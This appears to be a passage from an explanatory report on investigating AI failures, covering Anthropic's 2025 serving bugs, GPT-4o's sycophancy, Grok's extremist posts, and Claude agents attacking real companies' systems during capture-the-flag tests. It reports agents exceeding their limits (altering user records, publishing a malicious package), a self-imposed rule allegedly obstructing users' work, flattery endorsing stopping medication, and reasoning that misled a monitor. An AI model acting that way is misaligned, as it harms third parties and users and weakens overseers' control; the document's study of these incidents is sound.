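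Observing a model's behaviour cannot confirm this assumption, because other sampling methods produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line, each as long as its probability, and picks the token on which a random point falls. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the point falls at 0.25, on the second token. After a change, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The same point now falls on the first token, although the second has become twice as likely. The Gumbel-max method would certainly have picked the second token again.

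If the software used the Gumbel-max method and somebody stored the draws, the result of a replay is a fact about that machine. But a court might still hesitate to let liability depend on which of two equivalent sampling methods a programmer happened to choose. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, citing Haugh and Singal, who argue that counterfactual stability needs a justification specific to each application. Haugh and Singal also found cases where it permits counterfactuals it was meant to rule out. The guarantee also fails when the software discards unlikely tokens before it draws, as many systems do.

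Long replies also make it harder to interpret a test that reuses the same random draws. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve and reused the draws. The first sentences stayed the same, but the endings differed, with tears in Lyra's story and a kiss in Maeve's. In a larger test with 2,000 questions and two small models, they replaced one token in each answer and regenerated the rest. Reusing the draws kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did. But once two texts diverge, the 200th random number applies to a different sentence in each, so it is hard to say in what sense the randomness is still the same. The method is most convincing for the first few words after a change, and for harms that depend on those words.

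Storing the random draws takes little space, because the software only has to save the state of its random-number generator at each token, which takes 16 whole numbers in PyTorch. The seed alone isn't enough if an edit changes the number of tokens. If nobody stored the draws, investigators can use a technique from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to work backwards from the text to draws that could have produced it. Many sets of draws will fit, so the result is a probability rather than a yes or no.

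The same idea works across models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), two versions of Llama generate text from shared random draws. After a faulty update, engineers could use this method to estimate how many of the new version's bad replies the old one would also have given. They would also need reproducible arithmetic, because even with identical draws, a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

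## Faults in the serving system: Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

Rounding differences can change a word in a model's answer even when the serving software works as designed. In August 2025, bugs in the serving software for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, did much more damage. Early that month, users began to complain that Claude had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of degrading it on purpose. The company's engineers eventually found three separate bugs.

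Anthropic disclosed the faults in stages. Its first notice concerned a fault that had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025). *Model output quality* (2025), a series of Anthropic status notices from 9 to 17 September, reported two more bugs, one of which had lasted almost a month. Anthropic published its full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September. Nearly every figure about the incident therefore comes from the company.

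### The three bugs

| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected the routing rules |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | Rolled back the change |
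| Most likely token lost | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rolled back the change, then replaced the faulty operation |

The first bug involved the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a window of a million tokens, and on 5 August its routing software began sending ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to them. On 29 August, a routine change to *load balancing*, the way a service spreads requests across its servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. The company did not explain why they gave worse answers to short prompts.

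Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who bought Claude through cloud companies were less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

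The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty configuration on Anthropic's TPUs, which are AI chips designed by Google. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and the random draw, which was working correctly, sometimes picked them. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

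### How the most likely token disappeared

In the third bug, the model's probabilities were correct, but the software could drop the most probable token when choosing which tokens to sample from.

Claude's software chooses each token by *top-p sampling*. It ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. Each model is spread across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange results to produce the ranking, which takes time. Anthropic saved some of that time with *approximate top-k*, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens but may make mistakes about the least likely of those. Such mistakes should hardly matter, because the model would seldom pick those tokens.

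In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. As a simplified example, suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.401 and another rounds it to 0.40. If the software then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.401, it drops the most likely one.

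On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the December workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results, and like the mismatch, it could drop the most likely token. The workaround had probably protected that token from both faults, so nobody had reason to look for the second one until the workaround was removed.

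The engineers had correctly explained the symptom they saw in December, but they wrongly assumed that it had only one cause. They might have found the second cause by running the new code with and without the workaround at many batch sizes, although the bug would still have been hard to isolate.

Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as well. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k, which had once been too slow but which the engineers found during the investigation no longer was, and ran some further steps at 32-bit precision.

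### Why the investigation was slow

Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, because the early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. By then the bugs overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers noticed the difficulty this creates. In the last week of August, someone using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic could have run into the first two bugs and possibly the third, while someone using Claude through Amazon could have run into only the first. Their complaints together therefore did not point to a single cause.

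Anthropic's tests missed the problem too. Engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, did spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. But a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions in a 500-question benchmark. Getting all four wrong would lower the score by less than one percentage point, and such a score commonly varies by nearly two points by chance. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token early in a task might not affect the final result.

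The third bug was especially hard to study because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A complaint on social media therefore described a symptom without giving the engineers the prompt or the reply. Letting users choose to share a conversation through a feedback button is a sensible compromise, but it works only if users know that their complaint is of little use without the conversation.

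The most avoidable delay came on 29 August, when complaints jumped on the day of the load-balancing change. The engineers didn't connect the two because they had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. A dated list of changes beside a daily count of complaints would at least have shown that they happened on the same day.

### Was the degradation deliberate?

Anthropic denied ever reducing the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed explanation is the best support for this denial. The bugs account for the odd symptoms and for why users' experiences differed, and a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to insert Thai words into English answers. Anthropic also gave the compiler's developers a short program that reproduced the top-k fault, so people outside the company could confirm at least that bug.

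Anthropic published no routing records, so nobody outside the company could check the percentages or establish that the three bugs explained all the complaints. Finding real bugs also can't prove that a company did nothing else to degrade its answers. The reasonable conclusion in September 2025 was that the bugs were real and probably enough to explain the complaints, and that no public evidence pointed to deliberate degradation.

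In June 2026, however, Anthropic weakened some answers on purpose. When its new model Claude Fable 5 detected requests about building advanced AI models, it gave less effective help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protests, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. This doesn't undermine the 2025 account, since the purpose was different and the company had described the restriction in writing. But users can no longer assume that a poor answer is an accident, and they can't tell from the answer alone.

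The suspicion returned in November 2026, when several users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), relays a TechCrunch report on the dispute. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating start-up Keeper.AI, published logs in which Claude appeared to obstruct an engineer's attempt to match people by preferred race and skin colour. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that Claude had been trained to sabotage work. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, saying Claude held too firmly to rules it had written for itself during long tasks.

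Some accusers relied on Claude's own admissions. The software developer Drew Breunig replied that questioning a model proves nothing, because models nearly always apologise when accused, even if they made the right choice. Kozloski's logs are better evidence, but they record only what Claude did, not why. To test Arbus's explanation, investigators would have to rerun the same tasks with and without the rules Claude had written, and on models with different training.

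### The repairs, and a second failure in 2026

Besides fixing the individual bugs, Anthropic announced several changes after the 2025 incident:

- The exact top-k removes the operation that caused the third bug.
- A test for unexpected characters, run at deployment, should catch output corrupted like that of the second bug. It would miss a wrong English word, such as "never" in place of "usually".
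- Continuous evaluations on the live system address the routing error, which grew because of a traffic change after the original deployment.
- More sensitive evaluations address the noisy benchmarks that could not separate working software from broken software.
- New tools for tracing faults from users' feedback address the lack of access to conversations, without opening private ones more widely.

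None of these directly addresses the failure to connect complaints to recent changes, and none involves telling users when a fault has affected their requests.

A similar failure followed within seven months. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in its coding products. On 4 March, the company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after users objected.

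On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning just once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored work, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

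On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

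The earlier lessons held only in part. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the serving system was unaffected, which suggests better checks there than in 2025, although outsiders can't verify this either. But its evaluations again failed to reproduce the complaints at first, and overlapping changes again produced confusing reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they used. One change also hid another, as the December workaround had. An update to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

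The 2025 repairs were mostly to the servers, while the 2026 faults were in the system prompt and the ordinary code around the model, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. These measures fit the causes well. Having staff use the public version is probably the most useful, because employees on a different version can't notice a bug that occurs only in the public one.

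The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits, a form of compensation that its 2025 postmortem doesn't mention. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports cancelled subscriptions and quotes a user who doubted that Anthropic had found all the problems. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident, since many had assumed the fault was their own. That criticism is fair, and an early warning would also have let customers know to save their logs.

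### Showing that one request was affected

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot had used Sonnet 4, and the customer had asked about ibuprofen during the worst hour of 31 August 2025, when, according to the published figure, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. She could not win her case with that figure. Imagine 100,000 similar questions in that hour, with 3 harmful replies per 1,000 from the wrong servers and 1 per 1,000 from the right ones. The wrong servers would give 48 harmful replies to 16,000 questions, and the right servers would give 84 to the other 84,000. Even if the fault caused all 48, they would be only 36% of the 132 harmful replies, so she could not show that the fault was more likely than not the cause of hers.

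But if a record placed her request on a wrong server and the two groups of questions were otherwise alike, the probability that the fault caused her reply would again be at least 67%. She would need an identifier for the request, the pharmacy's log of its exact time, model and platform, and Anthropic's record of which server handled it. She would also need tests comparing the two kinds of server on questions like hers. For the other two bugs, the record would have to show the chip type and software version and, for the third bug, ideally the batch size. A Thai word in her answer would be good evidence of the second bug, but a fluent wrong answer would not identify any of the three.

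The public dates are too imprecise to replace such records. On 9 September, Anthropic said that the routing bug had been resolved and gave 4 September as its end date. In the postmortem eight days later, it said that the rollout of the fix was completed on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, but was still under way on Amazon's. Anthropic also listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the top-k bug in its first statement, but said in the postmortem only that the bug could have affected it.

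Claimants also have little time to get evidence. By default, Anthropic keeps business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, so their conversations from before 18 August were already due for deletion when the postmortem appeared. Routing records may be kept for a longer or shorter time. Anthropic calculated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, so it must have been able to link routing to individual users at some point. A claimant's lawyer should ask for those records first.

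## Faulty updates: GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's extremist posts in 2025

The bugs of August 2025 degraded Claude's answers without changing its training or its instructions. Earlier that year, OpenAI had changed its chatbot's training and xAI had changed its chatbot's instructions, and both got behaviour they said they had not intended. In April, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. New instructions led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to spread a racist conspiracy theory in May and to praise Hitler in July. Ezell and colleagues use GPT-4o and the May incident as examples of system factors, but the two kinds of cause have to be investigated very differently. xAI could test its explanation by deleting a few lines of text, whereas OpenAI would have had to train the model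 again, probably many times.

### GPT-4o: five days in April

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more dangerous, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US enforcement agencies.

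OpenAI calls this behaviour *sycophancy* and says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and explained the training.

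To make a new version, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

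The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that look good separately can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change moves 20% of the weight to the user ratings, the honest answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change shifts another 20 percentage points toward the ratings, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Engineers who tested each change alone would have seen the honest answer win both times.

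### What OpenAI knew before the release

The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. They didn't include a release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users.

OpenAI also ran *A/B tests*, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

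Only some expert testers had doubts; they thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh that impression against the good test results. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and admitted a week later that this was a mistake.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used, in part, to train the model. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well on the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were the only evidence in the process that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

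OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for a while. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if nobody recorded the discussion as a test result. But they leave different impressions of what the company knew, which matters for foreseeability. The Slack messages would be better evidence than either account.

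### What OpenAI established and what it guessed

There is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The complaints followed soon after the release, and OpenAI confirmed the change in behaviour. It also knew that the thumbs signal was new and that no release test covered sycophancy.

It is much less certain which change caused the flattery. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The Times was more definite, reporting that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's wording is safer to rely on, because neither account describes an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

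A system message may also have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the update had launched with one that had unintended effects. OpenAI doesn't list that message among the causes in either of its two accounts. If it contributed, some of the flattery came from instructions and would have been easy to test for.

To isolate which part of the training caused the flattery, OpenAI would have to retrain the update repeatedly, leaving out different components each time. Three components have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Training is also partly random, so a single run of each combination could be misleading. A company that has already withdrawn the faulty version has little commercial reason to pay for this.

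A rollback can stop the harm before anyone understands the cause, but it also brings back any faults in the older version. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

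### Grok: an unauthorised edit in May

xAI had its first public trouble with Grok's system prompt in February 2025. Users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it, and a senior engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, since outsiders could read the prompt and had caught the problem.

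On 14 May, Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The posts stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI eventually said that an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

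xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted. Grok produced a supposed text of the instruction when users asked, but this is weak evidence because language models often invent such details.

### Grok: old instructions return in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By 8 July, it was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and using a Nazi-themed nickname for itself. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon.

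xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), came late on 11 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, engineers had updated code that ran before Grok received its input. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, discarded instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

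The full statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reposts, lists eleven added instructions. Some were harmless, such as a rule to answer in the language of the post. xAI used ablation to find the harmful ones, and blamed three:

- a line encouraging Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "politically correct" people
- a line directing it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering
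- a line asking for engaging, human-sounding replies

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo hateful posts earlier in a thread.

An ablation needs fewer runs when the effect is large. If removing a line from the prompt cut extremist replies from 30% to 5%, an engineer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 35 runs of each version. Detecting a rare fault can take thousands of runs.

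Deleting one line at a time can still miss a cause when either of two lines is enough to produce the bad replies, because removing one leaves the other in place. The engineer can catch this by adding each line on its own to a clean prompt, but that test misses two lines that do harm only together. Eleven lines give 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations. Testing them all is a lot of work, but far less than 2,048 training runs.

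xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments" but gave no rates or numbers of runs. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much each line contributed or whether they acted together. After deleting the whole set, xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed, by its account, that the problem had gone.

### What the July explanation left out

xAI said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is fair as a description of what changed on 7 July, but too strong as an account of why Grok praised Hitler. The three lines ask for blunt and engaging replies that match the tone of a thread. Another model might have followed them without producing Nazi propaganda, so Grok's training probably contributed too. The statement also doesn't explain why instructions that xAI had apparently used before did so much damage when they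 returned.

xAI made a second change at almost the same time, editing Grok's published prompt around 6 or 7 July. Fortune (2025) reported that the new text instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was evidence for them. xAI didn't discuss this edit in its statement. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the extremist posts to the edit and reports that xAI withdrew the wording after the incident, then on 15 July brought back a prompt that allowed such answers.

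Timestamps on the posts could help separate the two explanations, because an antisemitic reply from before 11 p.m. on 7 July cannot have come from the added lines. Rerunning the same threads with the published edit alone, the added lines alone, both, and neither would be a better test.

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. He disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into its posts, and Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Those unprompted references seriously weaken Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users. They are easier to reconcile with xAI's later statement, because an instruction to be blunt and engaging could produce an unprovoked insult.

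Outsiders could at least examine the published prompts. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder reports that the 11 July version gave answers further to the right on more than half the questions, though answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. This is decent evidence that the prompts shifted Grok's political answers but didn't fully determine them. However, replaying a published prompt doesn't reveal instructions that other software adds to it, and xAI blamed such instructions for Grok's extremist posts in July.

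### A training cause that OpenAI did trace

Investigators can sometimes trace a behavior to its cause in training without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with later models, and engineers found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

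The engineers then compared how the reward signals had scored answers the model wrote during training, looking at answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal for the Nerdy personality scored answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions rose almost as fast, in relative terms, in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

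This is strong circumstantial evidence, though OpenAI didn't report the decisive experiment of training the same model without that reward. The method would also have been harder to use on GPT-4o's flattery, because engineers would first need a reliable way to score flattery before comparing flattering answers with honest ones, whereas a computer can count mentions of goblins.

The repair took longer than the diagnosis. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. For its coding agent, Codex, the company added a prompt instruction that suppresses the mentions without changing what the model learned. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so users can see how the model behaves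 without it.

### Did the preventive measures work?

| Promised measure | Stated cause | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: test for sycophancy before releases | No release test covered it | GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating |
| OpenAI: let doubts about behaviour block a release | Good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts | Users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar in November |
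| xAI, May: stop unreviewed prompt changes and publish the prompts | Someone got around the review | The July instructions came in through other code |
| xAI, May: monitor answers around the clock | Automated systems missed bad answers | The July fault lasted 16 hours |
| xAI, July: delete the old instructions, rebuild the system and add checks | A code update restored old instructions | Grok 4 had different faults within days |

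OpenAI's measures seem to have helped with the specific fault. A Stanford team of psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. GPT-5 was a new model, so the new release tests can't explain all of the improvement. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

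The broader cause, a reward signal with effects that nobody predicted, recurred in the goblin case. The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end.

xAI's May measures were too narrow. They protected the prompt from an employee, but in July a software update changed the text that reached the model. Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, worried in May that publishing prompts might turn out to be "transparency theater", and also called for audit trails of outputs. A log of the complete input to the model, with an alert for any unexpected change, would have been more useful in July than a published prompt. Monitoring did reveal the fault by the morning of 8 July,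 yet xAI left the bot running until the afternoon.

xAI announced another repair on 15 July, this time for its new model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, and found a viral joke about its own Nazi nickname. If users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. As Willison (2025) recorded, xAI changed the prompts to mitigate both problems. The first shows how the output of one incident can become a contributing factor in the next, even after engineers have deleted the instructions that caused the original posts.

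### How lawmakers and claimants used the explanations

On 21 July 2025, 16 members of the US Congress wrote to xAI. In their letter, Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they treated "unauthorized modification" as a reason to ask about the company's controls. They asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had put in place, what testing it did before each update, and whether there had been warning signs. They also wrote that xAI had blamed the May modification for a reply that cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the modification and the reply were connected.

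Blaming one employee therefore gives a company limited protection. It may show that management didn't want the output, but people can then ask why one person was able to change how a public chatbot responded. After the incidents in February and May, xAI would have found it hard to call another fault in Grok's instructions unforeseeable.

OpenAI's account is more candid and more useful to a claimant. In it, the company admits that it knew of the risk, had no release test for it, and launched the update despite testers' doubts. Those admissions lead to the questions Georgetown Law suggests for enforcers: who approved the update, what OpenAI's internal documents contain about sycophancy, and how the company told users that they had received sycophantic answers.

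In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, asking for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). In the letter, which is not a court ruling, they argue that sycophantic outputs are "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, and may breach existing duties to warn people and not to market defective products, as Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains.

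A person harmed while the April update was live might not need to know which reward signal caused the flattery. If OpenAI kept both versions, investigators could run the logged conversation many times on the updated model and on the previous one, then compare the rates of harmful replies. If the previous model gave the same advice just as often, the comparison would rule out only the update as the cause, and the claimant would have to challenge the design that both versions shared. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died before the update, make this kind of claim in a suit alleging that GPT-4o's sycophancy was a deliberate design choice (Fortune, 2025).

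## Explaining an agent's conduct: Claude's attacks on real systems during tests

OpenAI and xAI had to explain why a chatbot gave certain replies. An agent may take more than a thousand actions in a day, and it usually writes out its reasons as it goes. Investigators therefore have much more to read, including the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had written that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as the main explanation, but withdrew it six weeks later.

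### Four intrusions

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. No prompt listed which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks, as companies commonly do when measuring a model's capabilities.

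| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
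| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, searched elsewhere and broke into a stranger's system | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, tried to quit, and entered a third party's machine when the quit command failed | The model used up its token budget |

Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. Despite this isolation, an intruder got into one company's live database.

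### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the first search. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its transcripts and stopped its cyber evaluations. It found three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

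This search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company used AI agents to look for the relevant material so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

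Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first filtered them for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The second design is much safer because it doesn't rely on anyone's belief about which tests had internet access, and a mistaken belief about this caused the incidents. Finding the four incidents again is a useful check, but only on cases that the investigators already knew how to recognise. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic's tests of its monitors show that reasoning like Mythos 5's can mislead such a reviewer.

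### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The company reasoned that the models had been misinformed about the internet and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated.

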